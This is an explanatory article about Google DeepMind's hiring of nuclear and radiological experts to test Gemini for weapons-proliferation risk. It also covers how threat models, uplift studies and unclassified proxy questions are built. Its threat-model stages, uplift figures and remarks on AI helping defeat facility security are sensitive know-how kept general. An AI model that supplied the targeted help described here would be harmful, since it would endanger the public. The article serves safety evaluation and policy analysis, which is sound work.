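# Google DeepMind's search for nuclear and radiological experts to test Gemini for weapons risks

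## The job listings and the terms needed to read them

In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was advertising for a nuclear expert to test its AI models for weapons risks. The expert would have to assess, without using secret information, how much the models could help someone develop a nuclear weapon. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported the listing, and the technology site Futurism covered it on 20 October in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November the news site RuntimeWire found live listings for nuclear and radiological specialists but could not verify when Google had posted them.

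Companies that build large AI models test them before release, including for whether they could help someone make weapons that could kill many people. A model that can tutor a physics student can also answer questions from someone trying to build a nuclear weapon. Judging whether an answer gives real help or only repeats a textbook requires expertise in the field, and most people who build AI models do not know nuclear physics.

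Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, with its own research group Google Brain. Its main product is Gemini, a family of general-purpose models that answer questions, write text and computer code, and work with images and sound. Google DeepMind also makes specialised systems for video, music and robotics, but a member of the public with a question about nuclear physics would most likely ask Gemini. The listings repeatedly mention "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable current general-purpose models.

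Security officials use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and CBRNE when they include explosives. A nuclear weapon explodes through fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, or through a combination of fission and fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Weapons that use both are usually called thermonuclear. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material or exposes people to it without a nuclear explosion.

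Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the material and knowledge to make them, to states or groups that lack them. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives the standard example of reactor physics, which can serve a power plant or a weapons programme. A developer therefore cannot remove nuclear physics from a model without failing the engineers, doctors and students who have ordinary reasons to ask about it, so someone has to work out which kinds of help matter for proliferation.

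An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can or will do. In an earlier advertisement for this kind of work, *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)*, Google DeepMind compared it to writing exams for students, with models taking the exams. In red-teaming, testers act as someone trying to misuse the system and see what they can get from it. Evaluations give scores that testers can compare across models, while red-teaming can reveal failures that nobody thought to write a question about. Both depend on a threat model, a structured account of who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model could help them. Mitigations are the measures the developer then takes to reduce the danger, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and watching accounts for signs of misuse.

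### The nuclear listing of October 2026

The job is for a nuclear "subject matter expert", a specialist who writes, runs or grades tests in a particular field. The position is on a CBRNE team within Responsible Development and Innovation (ReDI), a larger group that runs safety evaluations to inform Google DeepMind's decisions to release a model.

To meet the minimum qualifications Wilkins lists, candidates need a PhD in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent practical experience. They also need to have collaborated with a US government laboratory and to know the policy side of at least one of "stockpile stewardship, nonproliferation, arms control, or threat reduction". Stockpile stewardship is the American programme for keeping existing nuclear weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. Arms control covers agreements that limit weapons, and threat reduction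 means securing or dismantling dangerous material and the programmes that produce it.

Google prefers candidates with experience in AI safety, skill in computational modelling, and time spent at "major laser user facilities", large laboratories where visiting scientists use powerful lasers to study matter under extreme conditions. It would also like someone who can design evaluations and mitigations around harmless scientific stand-ins for weapons topics. Only experience with a government laboratory is treated as essential, which suggests that Google expects to teach a physicist about AI rather than teach an AI specialist about nuclear weapons. Someone who has worked alongside such a laboratory is also more likely to know which knowledge is scarce and which is available in any university library.

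The duties centre on the risks of frontier models in what Google calls the nuclear domain, which it describes as "model assistance in fission, fusion, and thermonuclear weapons proliferation". Google also lists two branches of physics. Radiation hydrodynamics is the study of fluids so hot that radiation carries much of their energy, as in stars. Magnetohydrodynamics is the study of electrically conducting fluids in magnetic fields. Both have large open literatures in astrophysics and fusion research, which makes them typical of the dual-use problem. The expert must do this work in a "demonstrably unclassified and non-export controlled manner", so the tests cannot contain state secrets or technology that US rules forbid people to share abroad without a licence.

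Google offers a salary of $174,000 to $252,000 for this work, plus a 15% bonus. Google DeepMind advertised the same salary range for a software engineer to build defences against misuse of its models. The range probably reflects a pay grade, so it is weak evidence of how urgently Google wants a nuclear physicist.

### The nuclear engineer post of 2025

Google had been looking for someone similar for at least a year. By October 2025, it had advertised online for a nuclear engineer on a two-year contract in Mountain View, California. Another jobs site still had Google DeepMind's text in January 2026, and Google DeepMind's own job board still listed the title in April.

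The purpose was the same. The engineer would devise evaluation methods, help write questions and scenarios, and run studies, some recurring and some aimed at a particular question. The studies could include red-teaming and elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything a model can do. The engineer would then analyse the results and explain them to the people who decide on releases. The company would also use the results in its account of possible harms and its choice of mitigations.

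Google DeepMind's advertisement for an experienced nuclear engineer asked for someone "passionate and curious about the potential impact of AI on biology". The most likely explanation is that somebody adapted an advertisement for a biologist and missed this line. If so, the nuclear work followed a pattern the company had already set for biological risks.

| | Post online by October 2025 (Google DeepMind) | Listing reported in October 2026 (Wilkins) |
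|---|---|---|
| Title | Nuclear engineer | Nuclear subject-matter expert |
| Place in the company | ReDI | CBRNE team within ReDI |
| Subject of the tests | Radiological and nuclear risks | The nuclear domain |
| Degree | PhD in nuclear engineering, or in nuclear, particle or radiation physics | PhD in a field such as plasma physics or nuclear engineering, or equivalent practical experience |
| Government laboratory experience | Required of physicists, an advantage for nuclear engineers | Required of all candidates |
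| Rule that work stay unclassified | None in the text | Explicit |
| Base salary | $197,000 to $291,000 | $174,000 to $252,000 |
| Bonus | Yes, size unstated | 15% |

The scientific expertise Google sought changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it asked for experience in some mix of handling radioactive material, modelling how radiation travels, reactor systems, nuclear security, arms control, explosives and the production of fissile material, which can sustain a fission chain reaction. That is broadly a nuclear engineer's training. By 2026 Google had added plasma physics to the named degrees, alongside nuclear engineering, and had also added large lasers, the physics of very hot fluids and thermonuclear weapons. The tests may be moving towards more advanced physics, or they may have covered it all along, since the person in the 2025 role was to work with other specialists, including experts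 in nuclear physics.

The laboratory requirement became broader and in one respect looser. The 2025 text specified experience with a weapons laboratory or with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. It also named Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main national laboratories for that work. In 2026 every candidate needed to have collaborated with a US government laboratory. Collaboration is a weaker condition than employment, and not every government laboratory works on weapons.

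The most practical change may be the new condition that the work stay unclassified. The 2025 advertisement called for familiarity with weapons laboratories but did not mention this condition. A year later, it appeared among both the duties and the preferred skills. A plausible reason is that the people best able to write these tests have often handled classified information, and Google would need to be able to show that none had leaked into its questions.

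The base salary range fell by $23,000 at the bottom and $39,000 at the top between 2025 and 2026, or about 12% and 13%, but that alone doesn't show that Google valued the work less. Adding the 15% bonus to the 2026 figures gives $200,100 to $289,800, which is close to the 2025 base range, though the 2025 post also came with a bonus. Equity might explain part of the gap. The 2025 listing included benefits but no mention of equity, while a chemist's post in the same group offered equity and a lower salary.

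### The other roles

The nuclear expert would be one specialist among several, and the advertisements for the others give a rough picture of how the work divides.

In July 2026, the *Opportunities Board* listed a London job leading threat modelling for CBRN risks at Google DeepMind. The board is a jobs site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer careers and money to where they do the most good. According to the board's AI-written summary, the lead would refine the frameworks behind deployment decisions, design evaluations of dual-use risks, assess safeguards, and work with government and outside experts. A second listing, with "explosives" added to the title, appeared within a day of the first. The board described both in much the same terms, so they may well be for the same vacancy.

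Experts in each field then turn the threat models into tests. The fullest description of this work is in Google DeepMind's *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)*, which the company's job board marked as new in April 2026. The chemist would build tests of whether a model can help someone overcome the main obstacles to a chemical weapon, lead the technical side of red-teaming, and brief executives. Google says this advice will directly influence "Go/No-Go" decisions on deployment. It prefers candidates who know the Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for severe risks. For candidates who have worked in national security, it will accept classified or internal reports in place of published papers. The salary is $166,000 to $244,000. The July job board also listed openings for a senior virologist and a principal virologist.

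The evidence about the radiological expert is thin and rests on RuntimeWire's report of 9 November. The 2025 listing for a nuclear engineer is the best guide to what this expert might need to know, since it covered both nuclear and radiological risks and named radiation physics and the handling of radioactive material among the useful backgrounds. If Google now recruits separately for radiological risks, it has split a job it meant for one engineer in 2025.

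Google DeepMind also advertised for programmers to make the tests run. The *Research Engineer, CBRN* job, based in New York and listed online by October 2025, was to build and maintain evaluations, mitigations and the underlying software. An earlier advertisement, *Research Engineer, Responsibility (CBRN)*, had a deadline of 27 June 2025 and offered $248,000 to $349,000. The bottom of that range is close to the top of the range for the nuclear expert a year later. Google DeepMind seems to pay considerably more for the ability to build AI systems than for a doctorate in nuclear engineering.

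By October 2025, Google DeepMind had also posted a listing for a *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility*, to run and expand an existing red-teaming programme that covered CBRNE, cyberattacks and the social and emotional effects of models. The lead would attack the models directly and bring in outside testers.

Another Google DeepMind group works on defences against CBRNE misuse, cybersecurity risks and harmful manipulation. Its June 2026 listing, *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations*, includes safeguards both built into the model and placed around it. In a related advertisement, Google DeepMind made the engineer accountable for the safety and behaviour of the latest Gemini models. This is the clearest link in the listings between the CBRN work and the product the public uses.

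Like Google, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has sought experts in this field. Its July 2025 listing, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* (2025), advertised for a specialist in radiological and nuclear risks at $280,000 to $340,000. A year later, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting analysts to keep its AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

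### Four ways to read the nuclear listing

Wilkins found the listing odd even by the industry's standards and suggested that it might reveal a lot about the future that large technology companies have in mind. Someone who sees thermonuclear weapons mentioned in a Google job advertisement could suspect that the job involves any of several kinds of work. Employers advertise openly for most of these, so the nuclear listing can be compared with their advertisements.

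Google DeepMind has military customers, which gives some background to the suspicion that Google wants help with weapons, but its listing differs from an advertisement for real weapons work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported on 21 October, a day after the Futurism article, that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over the laboratory's current military contracts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertises for staff to assess the physics of nuclear explosions, simulate weapons in computer codes and carry out stockpile stewardship for specific weapons systems, whereas Google wants familiarity with stockpile stewardship as policy. Google's expert would study the assistance that a model gives, which the listing treats as a proliferation risk. The rule on secrecy also counts heavily against the suspicion, because the United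 States classifies nuclear weapon designs by law and nobody could design a weapon for the government in a demonstrably unclassified manner.

The nuclear listing uses the word "fusion" in a phrase about weapons proliferation, and the post is in the CBRNE team. Its vocabulary alone would not rule out a job in fusion energy, because the science is dual-use and fusion researchers also work with plasma physics, magnetohydrodynamics and giant lasers. Futurism filed its article under nuclear fusion and renewable energy, among other headings. Google DeepMind also has a fusion programme. SiliconANGLE's *Google's DeepMind and CFS are building an AI plasma control system* (2025) described its partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, whose planned Sparc reactor will need software to control the plasma inside it. However, Google advertises jobs in that programme differently. Google DeepMind's *Research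 Scientist, Fusion, DeepMind (Fixed Term Contract)*, posted on 7 July 2026, is about reaching milestones in fusion energy and predicting how plasma behaves.

Google's CBRNE listing is not about nuclear reactors for data centres, a third possible reading and a natural one for anyone who met the story in a data-centre trade publication. Google does buy nuclear power. *Our first advanced nuclear reactor project with Kairos Power* (Corio, 2025) announced a deal for 50 megawatts from a planned reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to supply the grid that serves some of Google's data centres from 2030. Corio is Google's head of data centre energy, a job well outside the AI laboratory. DatacenterDynamics' *AWS hiring for data center principal nuclear engineer* described a 2024 advertisement in which Amazon sought a reactor engineer with experience in designing and running large and small power plants,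 to work on nuclear fuel strategy and scrutinise particular power projects. Google's listing covers none of this work, and the 2025 post included reactor systems only as one of many backgrounds for a person who would write safety tests.

Testing models for misuse fits the job's title, team, duties and preferred skills. It also explains the unusual mix of physics and arms control policy, since the tester has to judge both whether an answer is correct and whether it would matter to someone who meant harm. Nuclear risks had received less attention than biological and chemical ones. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, suggested that AI developers may have thought it too hard to make progress without deep nuclear expertise and access to classified and highly sensitive information. Hiring a physicist with laboratory experience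 would give Google the expertise, but the work must stay unclassified, so Google would have to do it without the classified information.

The duties quoted from the listing concern assessing risk. A reader might still wonder whether the physicist would also be making Gemini better at nuclear physics, since AI companies, as Wilkins observes, have for years hired experts whose corrections go into training their models. Testing and training can overlap, because mitigating a risk can involve training. For example, an expert's judgement about which answers are dangerous can be used to teach a model to refuse them.

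### What a job listing cannot settle

The 2025 post had been on Google DeepMind's public job board and several other sites, so the Futurism headline's claim that Google was "quietly" hiring nuclear physicists is a stretch. It is also unclear how many people Google wanted. Wilkins describes a team of physicists and nuclear engineers, but the job title describes a single role, and one advertisement can cover one or several vacancies.

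It is also unknown whether Google hired anyone. The nuclear engineer's post was still on the company's job board in April 2026, at least six months after it first appeared. Perhaps nobody suitable had applied, Google wanted more than one engineer, or somebody forgot to take the page down. A person who started a two-year contract in late 2025 would have been in the job until late 2027, so the October 2026 listing is unlikely to be for replacing someone whose contract had ended. It could equally be for an additional team member or a second attempt to fill the same post, with a wider range of acceptable degrees.

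Futurism published on 20 October and RuntimeWire looked on 9 November, but the 2025 post shows that Google had decided at least a year earlier, in some form, that it needed a nuclear expert. This weakens the idea that a particular test result in the autumn of 2026 had alarmed the company. Google may well have had new reasons to hire by then, but nothing in the wording suggests one.

By October 2025 Google was already advertising for someone to maintain as well as develop nuclear and radiological evaluations, and for a manager to expand an existing red-teaming programme. This wording implies that some testing was under way, so an open vacancy doesn't mean that nobody had been doing the work. The listings don't show how good the testing was, how many questions it included or who had checked them. Google promises its chemist a direct effect on release decisions and tells its nuclear engineer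 that release decisions will use the results. But an advertisement can only describe the authority an employer intends a job to have, so the listings don't show whether a poor result has ever delayed a Gemini release.

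## How a threat model for nuclear and radiological misuse is built

Before a nuclear expert at Google DeepMind can write a test for Gemini, someone has to decide which kinds of help the test should look for. Gemini could answer many questions about reactor physics without bringing anyone closer to a weapon, but a single answer on a more sensitive subject might help a great deal. The threat modelling lead Google DeepMind sought in July 2026 would make these decisions for all CBRN risks.

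A threat modeller starts by listing who might want a weapon, then divides a plot into broad stages and asks what stops most people at each one. The obstacle may be a lack of knowledge, material or money, or the likelihood that the authorities will notice. An AI model mostly supplies knowledge, so it makes sense to look for dangerous help at the stages where a lack of knowledge is the obstacle.

AI companies don't seem to have agreed on a single threat model for nuclear risks. One aim of the *AI-Nuclear Workstream* at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is still to reach a shared understanding of threat models.

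### The actors

An individual has little money and has to do everything without attracting attention. An organised group can divide the work and raise more money, but each new member might talk to the police. A state has its own scientists, factories and territory, and its main worry is that inspectors or foreign intelligence services will discover the programme.

The choice of attacker can rule out a threat before any testing starts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a paper by the developers of a medium-sized open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), assumes a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. It leaves out nuclear weapons because such a person would struggle to procure the components, assemble them correctly and package them for delivery. It adds that these tests are important for frontier models, so Google could not use the same reasoning to skip them for Gemini.

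*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a much fuller example. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, asked volunteers to plan imaginary attacks with and without an AI model. For the radiological scenario, they wanted people who had taken at least one college course touching on radiation but had not finished a physics degree. For the nuclear scenario, they set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. They reasoned that slight training gives a person little advantage over a beginner, because introductory courses teach little about weapons and no university teaches how to smuggle nuclear material.

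The team also had to give its imaginary attackers a motive and a budget. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was a lone "incel", a member of an online subculture built on resentment over sexual rejection, with $7,500 to spend. The team judged that this ideology did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons, so for the nuclear scenario it invented a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000.

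Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled people for two reasons. Experts could already plan an attack without the model, so including them would make the model's effect harder to measure. Most companies' safety rules are also about whether a model makes someone dangerous who wasn't before. Both reasons are sensible if the worry is a lone attacker. But a specialist in one part of nuclear engineering may be a beginner in another, and could gain a lot from a model that supplies the missing knowledge. The design also cannot be used to assess the risk from states, whose programmes consist largely of skilled people.

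### The stages and what holds them back

Four broad stages are enough to show how the method works. The entries below are deliberately general and would differ somewhat for each actor.

| Stage | Main barriers | Where a model could help |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Knowledge, risk of discovery | Gathering and sorting scattered information |
| Material | Access, money, detection | Little directly for a small group, possibly more for a state that makes its own |
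| Construction | Knowledge, practical skill, equipment | Explanation, calculation, spotting mistakes |
| Use | Transport, police and border controls | Organising the work, but not carrying it out |

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs* (Stewart, 2024) lists five ways a language model might contribute to the production of CBRN weapons. It could suggest production processes, give technical assistance, write code to simulate a process, help design parts, and perhaps connect its user to manufacturing services. Most of these are forms of advice, but connecting a user to manufacturers could lead to a physical object being made.

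A modeller can also leave stages out. In the nuclear scenario that Gupta and colleagues used, the smuggler had to obtain enough material for a single weapon and move it across a border, but nobody had to plan how to build the bomb. This focuses the test on what is thought to be the main barrier, and it avoids having volunteers write about weapon design.

They took a base rate for this stage from records of past cases. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of high-threat nuclear material, which gives a possible success rate of about 17%. This figure is rough because the sample is small, unnoticed thefts are omitted, and material that stayed missing did not necessarily reach a buyer.

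### The argument from fissile material

Many people who know nuclear security are unimpressed by the idea of a chatbot that helps terrorists build a nuclear bomb. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, and nothing else will do instead.
2. A terrorist group cannot realistically make this material, so it would have to get it from a state's stocks, which sit behind guards and fortified barriers.
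3. A chatbot supplies information. It can't supply the material or take anyone past the guards.
4. Information is not the scarce ingredient, because enough to attempt a crude device may already be public.
5. A chatbot therefore changes a terrorist group's chance of success very little.

In the Vienna Center's study *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) describe access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a non-state group. They think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond such a group, but that it might manage a crude device using information that is already public.

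The claim about public information is the weakest of the premises. Even if everything a group needs is public, the group may fail to find it, understand it or notice which sources are wrong, and a model acting as a patient tutor could help with all three. The argument can still hold, because even a group that understood everything would need nuclear or radioactive material to build a weapon.

A more serious weakness is that the list assumes, without saying so, that information does not help anyone get the material. If it does help, the conclusion can be false even if the first two premises are true. Case Lackner and Kara start from the same bottleneck but draw almost the opposite lesson. They say that because lack of material is what stops a terrorist group, the urgent question is whether AI can help someone defeat the security around it.

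### States that make their own material

The argument also has little bearing on governments. A state can build plants to produce fissile material, but it needs engineers to run them, so the material stage depends partly on knowledge.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled staff that weapons programmes have always needed. They are particularly concerned about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people normally acquire by working beside someone experienced. They expect models to help produce the material for a weapon as well as design it. Companies could create this capability without intending to, because a model trained to be good at science and programming in general will acquire much of the relevant skill.

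According to Allison and Herzog, inspectors watch the production of fissile material for two reasons. Production is difficult, which slows a programme down, and it usually needs large buildings or releases detectable traces, which warns other countries. Final assembly of a weapon, by contrast, can take place in a small laboratory. If AI and advanced manufacturing together allowed a state to produce the material with fewer people and a smaller site, the world could lose some of both the warning and the delay. Inspectors have missed a large programme before, in Iraq, and its extent became clear only in 1991.

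They express the contest as a simple difference, which they call the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is a state's ability to hide a programme at time t, and D(t) is everyone else's ability to find it. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P(t) minus D(t), begins at −30, with the detectors ahead. The units are arbitrary, and the index is meant to show what follows if commercial AI improves P smoothly and quickly while governments improve D in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. It is not a forecast. AI can also raise D by helping analysts search satellite images and trade records, so it is not obvious which side AI helps more.

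Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to build new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have with complicated hardware. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it. This is a fair answer to the worry about adoption, but it doesn't show that good advice can replace years of practice with difficult machinery. On that question, they rely more on where AI seems to be heading than on evidence from any programme that has used it.

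### Attacks on nuclear facilities

Someone who wants to release radiation might attack a nuclear plant without stealing nuclear material or building a weapon. In its *Research Update* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum warned that frontier AI might help people overcome the physical, technical or logistical barriers that have so far made theft and sabotage difficult.

Case Lackner and Kara asked nuclear security specialists about this. They and the Forum, which paid for the workshops, held two online workshops for these specialists and people from AI companies, in July and October 2025, and consulted others separately. They considered only the most serious cases, which were theft of the material best suited to a crude weapon and sabotage that would harm people outside a plant's perimeter. They divided an attack into three stages: choosing the target, planning and acquiring skills, and carrying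 out the attack.

The specialists worried most that AI models could draw conclusions from huge quantities of scattered information. Nuclear plants leave a long public record in licence applications, environmental assessments and court cases, which a model could read in full much more easily than a person could. They therefore generally expected models to help most with choosing a target and planning the attack. They thought AI would make familiar kinds of attack quicker and better aimed rather than introduce wholly new ones.

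Some of the experts doubted that this was new, since older software can also search large collections of documents. Help that an ordinary search tool already gives should not count against Gemini in a test. An attacker would also probably still have to get inside the most dangerous sites. These judgements were about the models of 2025, and Case Lackner and Kara expected the risks to change as new abilities appeared.

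They want AI developers to stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive sites, but they put most of the responsibility on the nuclear industry and its regulators. An AI company cannot know the secrets of every plant, and a malicious user can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A good result for Gemini would therefore show only that malicious users could not get this help from Gemini.

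The specialists who met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 were concerned with a wider set of dangers. More than a hundred people attended the conference, and Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) described the outcome that June in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They warn that AI may eventually help states that want nuclear weapons get past the bottlenecks in building them, and that it could expose nuclear staff and facilities to attacks combining digital, physical and information methods. They rely on existing research for the point about bottlenecks. Herzog also co-wrote the paper on the Relative Advantage Index, so the two publications are not really independent.

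The article is more useful on who should judge the danger. Herzog and colleagues expect AI companies to be the first to notice a new ability, but say that weapons and conflict experts have to decide when it creates a concrete danger. They propose a standing forum for both groups. A physicist employed at Google DeepMind would be a partial substitute, with quicker access to the models but less independence from the company. Herzog and colleagues also report that government negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft of the 2026 review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

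### Radiological sources

Hospitals, factories and research laboratories routinely use radioactive sources, so these are far more widely held than fissile material. The argument from fissile material does not apply to radiological weapons. A weaker version might, because owners still have to guard dangerous sources and anyone handling them risks injury.

Specialists disagree about how strong that weaker version is. The European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* treats the difficulty of getting radiological material as a reason to worry more about chemical and biological weapons. Case Lackner and Kara note that sites holding highly radioactive sources raise the same security concern as other nuclear sites, but left those sites out to keep their project manageable.

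Past plots suggest that success is uncommon and the harm limited. Gupta and colleagues found 42 recorded plots in which someone apparently intended to release radioactive material. Three of them, about 7%, led to actual use, and the worst plot caused 50 casualties. Yet when they compared people planning with and without an AI model, the radiological scenario was the only one of four in which the added help passed their threshold. This is consistent with the idea that knowledge matters more where material is less of an obstacle.

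### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a plot has two steps that depend on knowledge and one that depends on material. An AI model raises a group's chance of completing each knowledge step from 0.5 to 0.8 but doesn't change its chance of completing the material step.

If the steps are independent, the probability of completing the plot is the product of the three steps' probabilities. If the material step has a probability of 0.01, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 without the model and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.0064 with it.

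| Chance of getting the material | Success without the model | Success with the model | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.64% | 2.56 times | 0.39 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 5% | 12.8% | 2.56 times | 7.8 percentage points |

The relative change is the same in both rows because the material step cancels out, but the absolute change is twenty times larger in the second. In a thousand attempts, the model would add about four successes in the first row and 78 in the second. For the first row, a newspaper could accurately report that AI more than doubles the chance of success, and the company could answer, also accurately, that AI adds less than half a percentage point.

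The first row illustrates the fissile-material argument. Even perfect knowledge could not raise the chance of success above 1%, because the material step has only a 1% chance of success. Better guarding of the material would also undo most of the increase from the model. Halving the material step to 0.005 would reduce the chance of success with the model to 0.32%, not far above the chance without it.

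Risk also depends on how much harm a successful plot would do, not only on the absolute change in its probability, and a nuclear plot could be vastly more destructive than a radiological one. If the first row stood for a nuclear weapon and the second for a radiological one, the added expected harm would be equal if a nuclear success were twenty times as bad. Twenty times seems a low estimate, given that the worst radiological case on record caused 50 casualties. So someone can accept every premise about fissile material and still think the nuclear case deserves testing.

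The assumption that the steps are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose that half of all groups are competent and complete each knowledge step nine times in ten, while the other half complete it one time in ten. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the chance of completing both is 0.41 rather than 0.25, because a group that completes one will probably complete the other. If competent groups also have a 0.018 chance of getting material and the others have a 0.002 chance, the average for that step is still 0.01, but the overall chance of success is about 0.73%, roughly three times the 0.25% given by simple multiplication.

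The same correction can make an AI model look less dangerous. If the model taught the weaker groups everything the stronger ones know, overall success would rise only from 0.73% to 0.81%, because the weaker groups would still be bad at getting material. If the model also helped with getting material, the chances of success with the model would be higher than the table shows, as would the relative and absolute changes. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts. Allison and Herzog suggest that states once deterred by the complexity of building a bomb may come to see it as feasible, in which case AI would increase the number of attempts as well as their chances of success.

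A tester can reduce the problem by asking for conditional probabilities, the chance of completing a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Gupta and colleagues told the experts who graded their volunteers' plans to estimate this for each stage. They also asked for a separate judgement of the whole plan, so the overall figure did not depend on multiplying the stage estimates.

### The user implied by Google's listing

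The advanced physics that Wilkins quotes from Google DeepMind's nuclear listing would help a trained physicist more than a beginner, and a physicist working for a state most of all. A smuggler with $75,000 would have little use for it. However, the threshold for CBRN risks in Google's Frontier Safety Framework refers to low to medium resourced actors. Google does not say in the listing whom it has in mind, so the skilled or state user is an inference from the choice of topics.

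Several explanations could reconcile the two. A trained physicist with no money or laboratory could count as poorly resourced. Google may also study risks outside its formal threshold, including proliferation by states. Or it may have included advanced physics because the subject is easy to test openly, since its large published literature would supply many of the harmless stand-ins that Google wants for weapons topics. In that case, the topics are better evidence of which skills Google can measure than of who would misuse them.

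The listing's wording best supports the explanation that Google wants to test openly, but that does not explain everything. Google names thermonuclear weapons among the risks to assess, and a poorly resourced group is unlikely to build one with or without Gemini. Google is probably also looking at state programmes to some extent.

What the expert ought to test depends on whether the threat model describes a state or a small group. For a state, the fair comparison is between what its scientists could do with Gemini and what they could do without it, and judging that takes someone who knows weapons physics. For a small group, the more important questions concern nuclear material, radioactive sources and the security of the places that hold them. A specialist in nuclear security would probably judge Gemini's answers to those questions better than a plasma physicist would.

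## Writing test questions without using secret information

Google DeepMind's expert has to turn the threat model, whether it describes a state or a small group, into questions for Gemini without using secret information. In the listing that Wilkins quotes, Google wants evaluations that are "demonstrably unclassified and non-export controlled" and suggests "developing dual use science proxies for weapons topics".

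A proxy is a harmless task that requires the same skill as a dangerous one. An expert who wants to know whether Gemini could find a mistake in a simulation of a nuclear weapon could give it a faulty simulation of a star instead. Both simulations track radiation through very hot matter, but astronomers publish their work on stars and anyone may discuss it.

Google's two conditions cover different things. Export-controlled information may not be secret inside the United States, but a company can still need permission to share it with a foreigner. According to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page, the department is responsible for authorising transfers of unclassified nuclear technology to foreign atomic programmes. The word "demonstrably" also means that a physicist's honest belief that a question is harmless would not be enough. Google wants to be able to show that it is,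 perhaps by citing a published source for every fact.

### Information that is secret from the start

In the United States, secrecy rules apply to nuclear weapons information even if no official has decided that it is secret, though such a decision is usually needed for other information. The Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear weapons information in a category called Restricted Data, and the detailed rules are in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. Restricted Data means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that officials have released from the category.

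This definition applies no matter who produced the data, which is why people call such information "born secret". New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides otherwise. The rules apply to any person or company that generates information which might be Restricted Data, so in principle a physicist who had never held a security clearance could create classified information while working at home.

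Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify information that someone produced without a government contract, and they must do it in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it need not reveal any details.

This is hard to reconcile with the presumption of secrecy. The rules could mean that a company's work on weapons physics is secret until officials clear it, or that the company is free to use the work until the Secretary signs something. A cautious company will treat the work as secret, since wrongly assuming it is free to use could bring criminal penalties.

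In 1979, the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, from publishing an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland that claimed to explain the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy argued that the article contained Restricted Data even though Morland had worked from public sources, and a federal judge temporarily barred its publication. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have limited what they could write afterwards, so they could not attend the closed hearing in their case. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what was said.

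The government dropped the case during the appeal, after other people had published similar information, and the magazine printed the article. The courts therefore never settled whether the government can enforce the born-secret rule against a private author. For AI testing, Morland's method is troubling because language models are also good at collecting scattered public facts and drawing conclusions from them. This ability most worried the security specialists whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted. A badly chosen question could lead Gemini to do what Morland did, and Google would then have the result on its servers.

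### Choosing a safe subject

Officials start from published presumptions about which subjects are secret. They generally treat basic science as unclassified, including mathematics and theoretical and experimental physics. The same goes for civilian power reactors (but not uranium enrichment), the general effects of nuclear weapons, and magnetic confinement fusion, in which magnets hold a hot plasma in place. They generally treat detailed weapon designs as classified, along with critical steps in producing nuclear material, and data on how materials behave in a nuclear explosion if the data is mainly useful for weapons. A particular fact can be an exception to these presumptions.

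The presumptions may partly explain the physics in Google's listing. Magnetohydrodynamics is central to magnetic confinement research, so an expert can write about it with little legal risk. Radiation hydrodynamics needs more care because it is basic physics when applied to stars but can also be applied to nuclear explosions. Someone who has used a large laser laboratory would know roughly where the published work ends, which could be one reason Google would like such a candidate.

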